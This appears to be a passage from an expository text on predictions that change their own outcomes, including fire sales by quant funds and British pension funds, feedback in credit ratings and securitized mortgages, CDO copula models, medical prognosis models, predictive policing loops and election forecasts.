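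Khandani and Lo think that a fund or bank with losses on mortgages sold a large portfolio of shares, because shares were easier to sell. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios, which then cut their positions too. Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this, because prices would have had little reason to return if the strategy had stopped working. A fund that started Tuesday with $100 and stayed at a leverage of 8 would have had $75 on Thursday evening and $93 on Friday. If it had halved its positions on Thursday evening, it would have had $84 on Friday.

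The funds had several reasons to own the same shares. They searched the same price records for the same known patterns, and many used commercial risk models from the same few suppliers. These models measure a portfolio's exposure to common factors, such as company size. A manager who used one to balance those exposures could still be exposed to other users' trades. The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because fewer institutions then combined bond trading with this kind of share trading, and because the share strategies had less capital and less leverage.

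They call their hypotheses tentative and their evidence indirect. The simulation reproduces the timing of the losses, but it doesn't use any fund's actual trades. Cont and Wagalath (2012), in *Fire sales forensics*, try to work out what was in the liquidated portfolio from changes in the correlations among 487 large American shares. They estimate that for each dollar of capital, it held $15 of shares and had sold short another $14. It hardly overlapped with the market as a whole, which would explain why index funds escaped the losses.

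The details of that portfolio are hard to trust. A table of how 487 shares vary together has 118,828 separate entries, and the liquidation period covers only four trading days. The method also assumes that nothing except forced sales changed the correlations.

Cont and Wagalath point out that their explanation doesn't require buyers to have disappeared. But Khandani and Lo (2011), in a follow-up also titled *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, concluded from trading records that market makers suddenly withdrew capital, starting on Wednesday, 8 August. Tuesday's losses came before the withdrawal, and the larger losses of Wednesday and Thursday came after it had begun. Illiquidity may therefore have made the crisis much worse without starting it.

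### British pension funds in September 2022

British company pension schemes have promised payments decades into the future. When interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to cover the same promises. Many schemes hedged this risk with liability-driven investment (LDI), which involves buying long-term British government bonds (gilts), partly with borrowed money. Gilts gain value when rates fall, so the scheme's assets grow along with the cost of its promises.

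When rates rise, both shrink and the scheme may be no worse off. But within days lenders want more security for their loans, while the saving on pensions arrives over decades. Suppose an LDI fund has £10 million of its own and £20 million of loans, and its gilts lose 10% when long-term rates rise by half a percentage point. It loses £3 million, and its leverage goes from 3 to 3.9. To return to 3, it must either get cash from the pension schemes or sell £6 million of gilts. If many funds sell, rates rise further and every fund has to find more cash.

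On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% the day before to about 5% on 28 September. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote to a parliamentary committee the following week that the four-day rise was more than twice as large as any other since 2000. Managers of liability-driven investment (LDI) funds had warned the Bank that some funds were about to owe more than they owned. Cunliffe estimated that this could lead to gilt sales of at least £50 billion, in a market where about £12 billion was traded each day.

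Gilts and pension promises did move together, so the hedge was sound. The risk planning failed because it relied on past moves in yields and on having time to collect cash from the schemes. Schemes that used LDI had come to hold so many long-term gilts that their own sales moved yields outside the past range. Some also sold corporate bonds and other assets to raise cash, which spread the pressure to markets that the tax cuts had affected much less.

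On 28 September the Bank promised to buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The tax cuts were still government policy, so the threat of forced sales must have caused much of the earlier rise. The Bank needed to buy only £19.3 billion of gilts before it stopped on 14 October. But yields were back to around 5% by 12 October, and they fell again when the government dropped most of the tax cuts. Any holder of long-term gilts would have lost money that autumn even without LDI.

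### Similar models, leverage or a common shock

Cont and Wagalath's formula multiplies the causes together. More leverage raises $f$, because a fund then has to sell more for each loss. Thinner trading and other funds with the same holdings both raise $\Lambda$. Halving any one of these halves $x$, so we can't meaningfully attribute 40% of a loss to leverage and 30% to crowding.

Leverage was essential in all three episodes, because an investor without debts can usually wait out losses. But it doesn't explain why some prices moved more than others. LTCM's leverage in early 1998 was about 27, which was also the average for the five largest American investment banks at the end of that year. The common shock mattered most in 2022, when the tax cuts gave everyone a reason to pay less for gilts, and least in August 2007, when the heavy losses began while the market as a whole was rising.

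The evidence that investors used similar models is weaker than the evidence that they had similar holdings. Investors could notice the price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell without a sophisticated model, since academics had written about it in 1990, and MacKenzie thinks that models mattered less to LTCM's trading than most people assume. British pension schemes bought the same gilts because they had made similar promises and valued those promises in similar ways. August 2007 is the best example of shared models, since computers chose the shares, but even there the overlap in holdings is inferred from prices.

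Traders can also make a forced sale worse without holding the same positions. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) analyses traders who exploit a forced seller by selling first, as some did to the portfolio insurers in 1987. Something similar seems to have happened to LTCM, which had to buy Treasury bond futures to close its positions. MacKenzie cites an analysis of Chicago trading records in which market makers bought the same futures a minute or two before LTCM's broker did.

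A single investor can be large enough to do the damage alone. In 2012 the bank JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion while closing a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts that insure against default. Cont and Wagalath calculate that including the price impact of the bank's own selling would have raised their estimate of its five-month VaR from about $0.5 billion to $10.5 billion. Their calculation uses the speed at which the bank actually sold, which was known only afterward. A fund in a crowded trade would find such an estimate harder to make than JPMorgan would have, because it would need to know the size of other investors' positions as well as its own.

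## Credit scores and ratings that change the chance of default

A credit rating can change how much an issuer owes, whereas a sell-off by funds lowers a bond's price but leaves the issuer's debt the same. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade companies and securities by how likely they are to default, and credit scores do much the same for individuals. Lenders charge more to borrowers with poor grades, and the extra interest makes default more likely, so a pessimistic forecast can help make itself come true. Lenders also learn which facts a model uses and may stop checking the others, which makes the model's forecasts too optimistic.

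### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose 1,000 small firms each borrow $100,000 for a year. When the loans fall due, 80 of the firms will have less than $109,000 available for repayment, and another 60 will have between $109,000 and $117,000. The lender charges 9% interest if its model forecasts a default rate below 10%, and 17% otherwise. Firms that default repay nothing.

| Forecast default rate | Each firm owes | Firms that default | Lender gets back per $100 lent |
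|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $109,000 | 80 (8%) | $100.30 |
| 14% | $117,000 | 140 (14%) | $100.60 |

Forecasts of 8% and 14% are both stable, and the lender roughly breaks even with either. The lender's first forecast determines which one it ends up with. Starting at 9% leads to a default rate of 8%, and starting at 11% leads to 14%.

A lender that tested for feedback by lowering its default forecast from 14% to 13% would find none, because it would still charge 17% interest. But lowering the forecast to 8% would reduce the actual default rate by the same six points. The average feedback strength between the two stable points is therefore 1, although it is zero close to either of them.

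Competition might not help. A rival could break even by lending at 9% to the firms paying 17%. But if the rival calibrated its model on the same firms, it would expect 14% of them to default and a loss of about $6 on every $100 lent at that rate.

Suppose the firms are paying 9% and a mild recession leaves 30 more of them with almost no money. The default rate rises from 8% to 11%, the refitted model moves the firms into the higher-rate group, and 17% of them default. The recession itself accounts for three percentage points of the nine-point increase. When it ends, the default rate falls only to 14%, because the firms are still paying the higher rate.

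### Several accurate ratings for one firm

Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, analyses this loop for a company and a rating agency that wants only to be accurate. The company's cash flow varies at random, and the interest on its debt rises when its rating falls. Its shareholders keep paying until the cash flow drops to a level $\delta_B$, at which they prefer to default. The agency chooses $H$, the cash flow that a firm needs for each rating, so that every rating matches the true probability of default over a set period. An equilibrium is a pair that satisfies

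$$\delta_B^* = \delta_B(H^*), \qquad H^* = H(\delta_B^*).$$

If the agency raises its requirements, the company's rating falls, its interest bill grows and its shareholders let it default sooner. The agency must then raise its requirements again to stay accurate. Manso finds the equilibria by letting the agency and the company respond to each other until neither changes, much as a lender retrains a model. The most lenient starting requirements lead to the equilibrium with the fewest defaults, and the harshest lead to the one with the most.

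The ratings are accurate in both equilibria, but the costs can differ greatly. In Manso's main numerical example, bankruptcy destroys about 10% of the value of the firm's assets in the harsh equilibrium and almost nothing in the lenient one. When there are several equilibria, a small shock can eliminate the lenient one, as the recession did in the loan example. An accurate agency may then have to cut a rating by several grades at once, which analysts call a credit cliff.

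Feedback alone doesn't guarantee more than one accurate rating. The numerical example assumes that cash flow tends to return to a long-run average. Manso shows that if cash flow instead follows the random process that Black and Scholes assumed for share prices, there is always exactly one equilibrium, even though the rating still affects the interest rate.

Some loan contracts contain rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate or impose other penalties after a downgrade. The energy company Enron had several when it collapsed in 2001. A few days later, Standard & Poor's explained why it usually left such clauses out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso argues that ignoring them makes ratings inaccurate, since two otherwise equal firms will default at different times if only one has triggers. In 2002 Moody's began to test whether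 firms could survive their triggers. Manso objects to downgrading firms that fail the test, because it shows only that a harsh rating would make them default, and a lenient rating might be just as accurate.

Having more rating agencies could make matters worse. If a contract uses the lower of two ratings, only the harsh equilibrium remains, because either agency can cause it by being stricter, while only the lenient one remains if the contract uses the higher rating. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

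There is good evidence that ratings affect interest rates. In April 1982 Moody's divided its grades more finely, so that an A-rated firm became A1, A2 or A3. Kliger and Sarig, whose study Manso cites, found that bond yields moved in the direction of the new grades. News about the firms hadn't prompted the new grades, so the grades themselves probably caused the change in yields. But the study doesn't show how many firms defaulted because of higher interest, or whether any real firm had two accurate ratings. Those parts of the argument rest on the model.

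### Lenders who stopped checking

A mortgage lender that keeps its loans loses money when borrowers default, so it has a reason to look for information that a credit score leaves out. A loan officer might learn that an applicant's job is about to disappear, or that an appraiser has exaggerated the value of a house. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) calls this soft information, because the lender can't prove it to anyone else. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house are hard information.

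Securitization, the sale of loans to investors as part of a pool, weakens a lender's reason to check applicants beyond their scores. Suppose 100 applicants with the same score each want $100,000. Checking them would cost $500 each, or $50,000 in all, and would identify five whose loans would each lose $40,000. Checking would save $200,000 for a lender that keeps every loan but only $40,000 for one that sells 80% of its loans, so the second lender stops checking and lends to all 100. The default rate for that score goes up, but investors can't tell when they buy, because the hard information they see is the same either way.

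Rajan and colleagues tested this idea on American subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit records, issued between 1997 and 2006. Their data covered over 90% of securitized subprime loans. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% to almost 85% over the period. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in borrowers' interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially a low one, as one would expect if loan officers had stopped using what they learned in interviews.

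They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, with only hard information and the loan terms as inputs, and used it to forecast defaults on later loans. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans issued in 2004 would default within about two years, but 13.9% did.

| Year of loan | Shortfall in predicted defaults, model fitted to 1997–2000 (percentage points) | Shortfall after refitting on all earlier loans (percentage points) |
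|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 |

Refitting removed only about 40% of the error. A lender at the time would have done worse, because the refitted model for 2006 used two-year default records that nobody could have had when the 2006 loans were issued.

Falling house prices appear to explain only part of the error. Rajan and colleagues point out that the model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising. When they gave the model each state's actual house prices for the two years after a loan, which no forecaster could have known, about half of the error remained. When they forecast defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 with a model fitted to slightly earlier loans, the average error was close to zero. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for borrowers who had not documented their income, for whom soft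 information matters most.

This is strong evidence that the relationship between credit scores and default changed, but weaker evidence about why. Rajan and colleagues didn't know how much each lender securitized, and their data contain no loans that lenders kept, so they couldn't compare sold and unsold loans from the same year. Anything else that made subprime lending riskier year by year could account for part of the error.

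The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes a more active response by lenders, who had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if unreported ones suggested a worse borrower. This resembles Goodhart's law, since credit scores became less reliable as investors relied on them to set prices.

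### What correlation did to a pool of mortgages

Banks packaged the loans into mortgage-backed securities, which they divided into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses nothing until the others are worthless. Lower tranches were harder to sell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis, describes how the collateralized debt obligation (CDO) created new demand for them. A CDO is also a pool divided into tranches, and many CDOs consisted largely of lower tranches of mortgage securities. Most of the new pool could then get a top rating.

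The size of the top tranche depended on how likely the assets were to default together. Rating agencies usually modelled this with a Gaussian copula, which combines each asset's separate chance of default into a probability distribution for the whole pool. In the simplest version, asset $i$ has a hidden value

$$A_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

and defaults if that value is too low. $M$ is the state of the economy, $Z_i$ is the asset's own luck, and both follow standard bell curves. The correlation $\rho$ determines how much the shared part matters. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace the approach to the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, who solved it for a large pool of similar loans. If each defaults with probability $p$, the chance that no more than a fraction $x$ of them default is

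$$P(L \le x) = N\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}\,N^{-1}(x) - N^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $N$ is again the bell curve's cumulative distribution and $N^{-1}$ is its inverse. The correlation doesn't change the average number of defaults, but it determines how often many occur at once.

Consider a top tranche that is safe unless more than 20% of the pool defaults, and assume that a defaulted asset is worth nothing. The formula gives these chances of a loss:

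| Correlation ρ | If each asset has a 2% chance of default | If each asset has a 10% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 17% |

Issuers benefit from a low correlation because more of the pool can get the top rating. If an agency accepts a 0.5% chance of loss for that rating and each asset has a 2% chance of default, the top tranche can be 78% of the pool at a correlation of 0.3 but only 54% at 0.6.

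When Standard & Poor's introduced its CDO model in 2001, it used a correlation of 0.3 between two securities backed by subprime mortgages, the same figure it used for two companies in one industry. A company can fail because of its own bad management, but the problems of individual borrowers largely average out in a pool of thousands of mortgages. A security backed by such a pool is more likely to fail because of something widespread, such as a fall in house prices, which will also hurt similar securities. The true correlation between these securities was therefore probably much higher than 0.3.

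The table also suggests that the chance of default mattered at least as much as the correlation. Doubling the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 makes a loss between three and four times as likely, while raising the chance of default from 2% to 10% makes it about twenty times as likely. Rating agencies estimated defaults on subprime mortgage securities from records that began only in the 1990s and covered a period when house prices rose almost continuously. If lenders were also checking borrowers less, as Rajan and colleagues argue, those records described better borrowers than the ones getting new loans.

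### Designing securities to pass

For *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, a companion article on how banks used the copula, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) interviewed people who built CDOs to suit the rating agencies' models. Two had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still support a large enough top-rated tranche. Another had worked for a firm that sold such software to investment banks.

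The use of the models also removed a safeguard. The traditional buyers of the lower mortgage tranches had usually examined the underlying loans carefully. CDO managers wanted the same tranches mainly for their ratings and yields, and their demand displaced the careful buyers. Investors were then less likely to notice when a lender made a bad loan.

MacKenzie and Spears count this gaming as counterperformativity because it meant that using models that assumed few defaults and modest correlation helped cause many defaults at once. Easy credit may also have made the models look right for a few years, because borrowers who are struggling to pay can often refinance or sell when house prices are rising.

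Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had held its top rating (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009, *The Credit Rating Crisis*). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. A downgrade is a revised forecast rather than a loss, but the losses were also large. MacKenzie and Spears cite losses totaling $115 billion on mortgage-based CDOs at four firms, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG.

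The models were not the only source of error in the ratings. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that an agency's direct model output was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received. The agencies had a financial reason to be generous, since issuers paid them. According to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies doubled their combined annual revenue to more than $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating complex products.

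Manso suggests that a small fee from each borrower, paid until the borrower defaults, would encourage rating agencies to choose the lenient equilibrium. For this to work, the fee must be small compared with the value of the agency's reputation. That condition may not hold when a few large issuers dominate a market, as Manso notes they did in mortgage securities. He cites a study which found that agencies gave large issuers of these securities unduly favourable ratings.

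### A formula its users distrusted

In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) described the copula as a formula so profitable that its users largely ignored warnings about its limits. The inquiry commission similarly wrote that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the rating agencies. MacKenzie and Spears found more skepticism among quants, the mathematicians who build models for banks and hedge funds. Of the eight they interviewed before the crisis began, five gave an opinion of the copula, and four of those disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it. Only the most junior came close to defending it, and even he thought it underestimated extreme events.

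One complaint was that the copula needed a different correlation for each tranche of the same pool, although in theory the whole pool had a single correlation. This pattern resembles the volatility smile in option prices. But unlike the options traders who used Black's sheets, none of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees thought they could profit from the discrepancies, so they adjusted the model to fit the market.

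Banks kept using the copula partly because of bonuses. A credit derivative might run for ten years, and traders wanted to count the whole expected profit in the year they made the deal. Accountants and auditors would allow this only if the valuation looked credible, which usually meant using the same model as everyone else. Risk controllers also used the standard model, so the hedges of a trader with a better model would have looked wrong to them. Those hedges might also have lost money for years while other banks kept pricing with the copula.

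J.P. Morgan's quants developed the version that became standard, but the bank didn't adopt it for its valuations until a year later, after its competitors had. By then the model predicted the next day's prices well because other banks were using it with similar inputs. Its use in banks was therefore partly self-fulfilling, even though rating agencies' use of related models was counterperformative, meaning that it made those models less accurate.

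Five opinions are a small sample, and the quants who gave them mostly worked with CDOs made of corporate debt. Those CDOs lost money in the crisis, sometimes a billion dollars at one bank, but not enough to destroy a large bank. The catastrophic losses came from mortgage-based CDOs, which other departments often handled with much less modelling. MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare. The firm had relied on the rating agencies and had no model of its own.

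## The same feedback in medicine, policing and elections

A poor credit rating makes default more likely by raising a borrower's interest payments. A forecast affects the outcome more directly in an intensive care unit, where doctors may stop life support because they expect the patient to die. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, imagine a 62-year-old called Hans in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His test results are bad, and his doctor and family agree to end treatment. He then dies, so nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

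*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it happens. If Hans, a patient predicted to die, would have died anyway, the prediction changed only how he died. The hospital's records look the same whether or not the prediction changed the outcome, and doctors who count his death as a correct prediction will be a little more confident about the next patient like him.

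### Harm that raises the accuracy score

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can cause such deaths and still pass its tests. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital ends up treating the patients who gain nothing from it.

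Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these invented results:

| Tumour | Forecast survival | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when doctors follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Following the model leads to 20 more deaths. Medical researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 despite the additional deaths.

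Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in their proof that, with only two groups, the AUC is the average of two fractions. One is the share of survivors who had the high forecast, which rises from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 80. The other is the share of the dead who had the low forecast, which rises from 60 out of 100 to 80 out of 120. Every extra death in the low-forecast group raises both fractions. So however accurate the model was at the start, the AUC can't fall if a hospital stops giving patients with poor forecasts a treatment that was helping them.

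A change in AUC can thus be good or bad news, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Before the model | Patients who get treatment now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone got treatment | Those with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody got treatment | Those with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone got treatment | Those with poor forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
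| Nobody got treatment | Those with poor forecasts | Harm | Benefit |

Comparing forecast with actual survival rates would expose the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's forecasts match the actual rates both before and after its release, its use has made no difference to patients, either because doctors treat everyone as before or because the treatment they changed had no effect.

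But researchers make this comparison much less often than they calculate an AUC, and when they find a mismatch, they usually refit the model. The refitted model forecasts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital goes on withholding radiotherapy from them, and 20% survive. This is a stable point, so the model's forecasts will be right every year.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. An intensive care unit offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The unit refuses ECMO to such patients, they die, and after retraining the model predicts 0%. ECMO may improve over the following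 years, but the model's predictions for transplant patients can't reflect this because none of them receive the treatment.

The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, but the study used no patient data. Doctors do use forecasts to decide against aggressive treatment. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer exists partly to spare patients with a poor prognosis from it. This doesn't show that the score harms anyone, because the treatment may be futile for those patients.

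### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Most hospital deaths after resuscitation follow a decision to limit or withdraw treatment. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 comatose patients treated at one centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. In that group, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. Nobody knows what more treatment would have done for the other 1,431. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after less than full treatment.

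Thirty-eight experts reviewed these 1,431 cases, usually three or four to a case. Each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert thought so | Cases where all the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% | 16% |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

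The study's main result, 64%, combines a very low threshold with the opinion of the most optimistic expert. The median estimate was below 1%. But the experts may have been too pessimistic, because they knew the patients had died and had learned from cases like these. They did recognise 30 patients who had recovered, whose files the researchers had mixed in with the others, but nobody can check the estimates for the patients who died. If all 1,431 could have recovered, the rate of good outcomes would have been 86% instead of 26%, and the data alone can't narrow that range.

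Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. None had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome.

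A single bad sign in the first week was unreliable. Among patients who later did well, 5 of the 29 tested were missing pupil and corneal reflexes, and 2 of 19 had the worst type of brainwave pattern. By the end of the second week, the figures were 1 of 33 and 0 of 20. Sixteen patients had two or more bad signs by then, and none of them had a good outcome.

This is evidence against a large self-fulfilling bias. Goetze and colleagues cite a Korean registry and an Italian study that also found no good outcomes among patients with two bad signs, in settings where withdrawal of life support played little or no part. They also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results were as bad as those of people who did poorly despite continued care, or worse. But sixteen patients is a small group. If the true chance of a good outcome were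 17%, a group that size would still have no good outcomes about one time in twenty.

The German and Pittsburgh results are compatible because the decisions came at different times. In Pittsburgh, half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons happened within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. The German test results became reliable only in the second week. Doctors also don't always wait for a clear prognosis. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. Self-fulfilling prophecies are therefore much more likely when doctors decide early on a single bad sign than when they wait for several.

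### When the treatment works

If doctors act on a model's warning and prevent the outcome it predicted, the model will look less accurate than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. When it predicts a high risk, doctors give the patient fluids and hydrocortisone, which may prevent the shock. An evaluator who compares forecasts with outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk.

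Suppose a risk model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of shock and another 100 a 10% risk, and that both figures are right if nobody acts on them. Treatment cuts the rate of shock in the high-risk group to 15%.

| | No one acts on the forecasts | Doctors treat the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of shock, high-risk group | 40 | 15 |
| Cases of shock, low-risk group | 10 | 10 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.56 |

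The model has prevented 25 cases of shock, but its AUC is now only slightly better than chance. A hospital that judged it by accuracy might switch it off, and the number of shock cases would return to its old level.

Retraining can do the same damage less visibly. The refitted model gives the high-risk group a risk of 15%. If doctors treat only patients above 20%, they stop treating this group, and 40% of its members go into shock. The next refit raises the estimate back to 40%, and doctors resume treatment. The forecasts alternate for the same reason as in the example of the regulator who rescues failing banks. A hospital that retrains once a year would leave its high-risk patients without early treatment every other year.

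Models that forecast hospital readmission have the same weakness. A high forecast may lead to follow-up care that prevents the readmission, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) explain in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A patient who knows this might also exaggerate symptoms to get the extra care, much as CDO builders gamed rating models.

One model's success can also make the data used to train another misleading. If a shock warning saves patients, a separate model of hospital deaths, trained on the same records, will underestimate how dangerous the early signs of shock are without treatment. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such effects, including doctors' responses, using records of 130,000 real critical care admissions in New York and Boston. Belli (2023) reports in *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive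 AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* that they tested three situations: retraining a model after use, building a new model after another had been in use, and using two models at once. They found that using models in care can make them perform worse. Vaid described the result as a "model-eat-model world" and recommended that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected.

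### Patrols and the crime record

Police forces use predictive policing programs to decide where to send patrols. The programs forecast crime from past records, and some of those records exist only because an officer was there to see the offence. An area with many patrols will therefore have more recorded crime than an area with the same amount of crime but few patrols. If the police then send more patrols to the first area, the gap in the records widens, even if crime itself has not changed.

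*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball one in area B. Every morning the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

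Suppose the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either area. The right policy is to split the patrols evenly, but the urn settles at an even split only by luck. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A few chance discoveries in the first weeks have a lasting influence because they affect where the officer looks next.

If the areas differ, the urn exaggerates the difference. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The next ball that the police add is red with probability

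$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}.$$

Ensign and colleagues model predictive policing as an urn of balls labeled A or B, for two neighborhoods. A ball is drawn at random to decide where police patrol, then put back, and another ball with the same label is added if the patrol finds crime. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of A and B balls, the probability that the next ball added is an A is 47.6%, which is the share of patrols that A should get. But once A's share of the balls falls to 47.6%, the probability drops to 45.2%, and it keeps dropping. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

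The urn can take a very long time to get close to its final result. A's record grows roughly as B's record raised to the power $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$. If the two records start equal, then by the time B's has grown a thousandfold, A's has grown about 530-fold, and A still gets roughly 35% of the patrols. For areas this similar, the theorem gives the direction of the error, but a police force might never see the final result.

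The drift can be much faster when the starting records are lopsided. Ensign and colleagues took figures for Oakland, California, from earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, but estimates of drug use based on health surveys suggested 3.69 drug incidents a day in the first and 2.36 in the second. By those estimates, the first area should get 61% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

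Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the loop, because people can call the police from an area without patrols. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper assigns the first Oakland area about 66% of the patrols, not far above the correct 61%. Runaway feedback therefore depends on a force relying mainly on crimes its own officers find, as it might for drug offences. However, when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes rather like earthquakes followed by aftershocks, it seemed to remain vulnerable even when the data included many reported crimes.

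Their correction is to discard some of the discoveries. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, and crime is equally common in both, they will find nine crimes in A for every one in B. Ignoring 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B leaves equal numbers. With this filter, the simulated urns settled near the correct shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated noisily around the correct values. A police force can apply the filter to the data without changing the program.

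The correction works because the urn model assumes that crime rates stay the same wherever the officer goes, so the feedback comes only from what the police record. The model also assumes that discoveries and reports reflect the true amount of crime in each area. Ensign and colleagues warn that reporting is skewed by place and type of crime, and that their correction may fail as a result. Patrols may also deter crime, which would make a forecast partly self-defeating. The study is a simulation, so it can't show how large these effects are in a real city.

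*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests correcting medical models in a similar way, by giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This could help where some doctors ignored the prediction and continued treatment. It would not help with the transplant patients in the ECMO example, because none of them received the machine, so the record contains no survivors to give more weight to.

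### Election forecasts and turnout

Herbert Simon's work on public predictions dealt with polls that give each candidate's share of the vote. Many modern forecasts instead give the chance of winning, which can be a very different number. If a candidate is forecast to get 52% of the vote and the forecast's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of winning is 84%. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide and may not bother to vote.

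Each step of this argument could fail. Readers may understand the number correctly, and those who expect a landslide may vote anyway, out of duty or party loyalty. Campaigns also respond to forecasts and may work harder to get their supporters to vote. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, Simon considered both bandwagon effects, in which a forecast moves voters towards the leader, and underdog effects, in which it moves them towards the candidate who is behind. A bandwagon effect would offset some of the votes lost when the leader's supporters stay at home.

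The effect of forecasts on turnout is hard to measure in real elections, because a race that looks safe might draw fewer voters even if nobody published a forecast. An experimenter could avoid this problem by showing people different forecasts at random in a made-up election, but this would leave out the habits and loyalties that bring people to vote in real elections.

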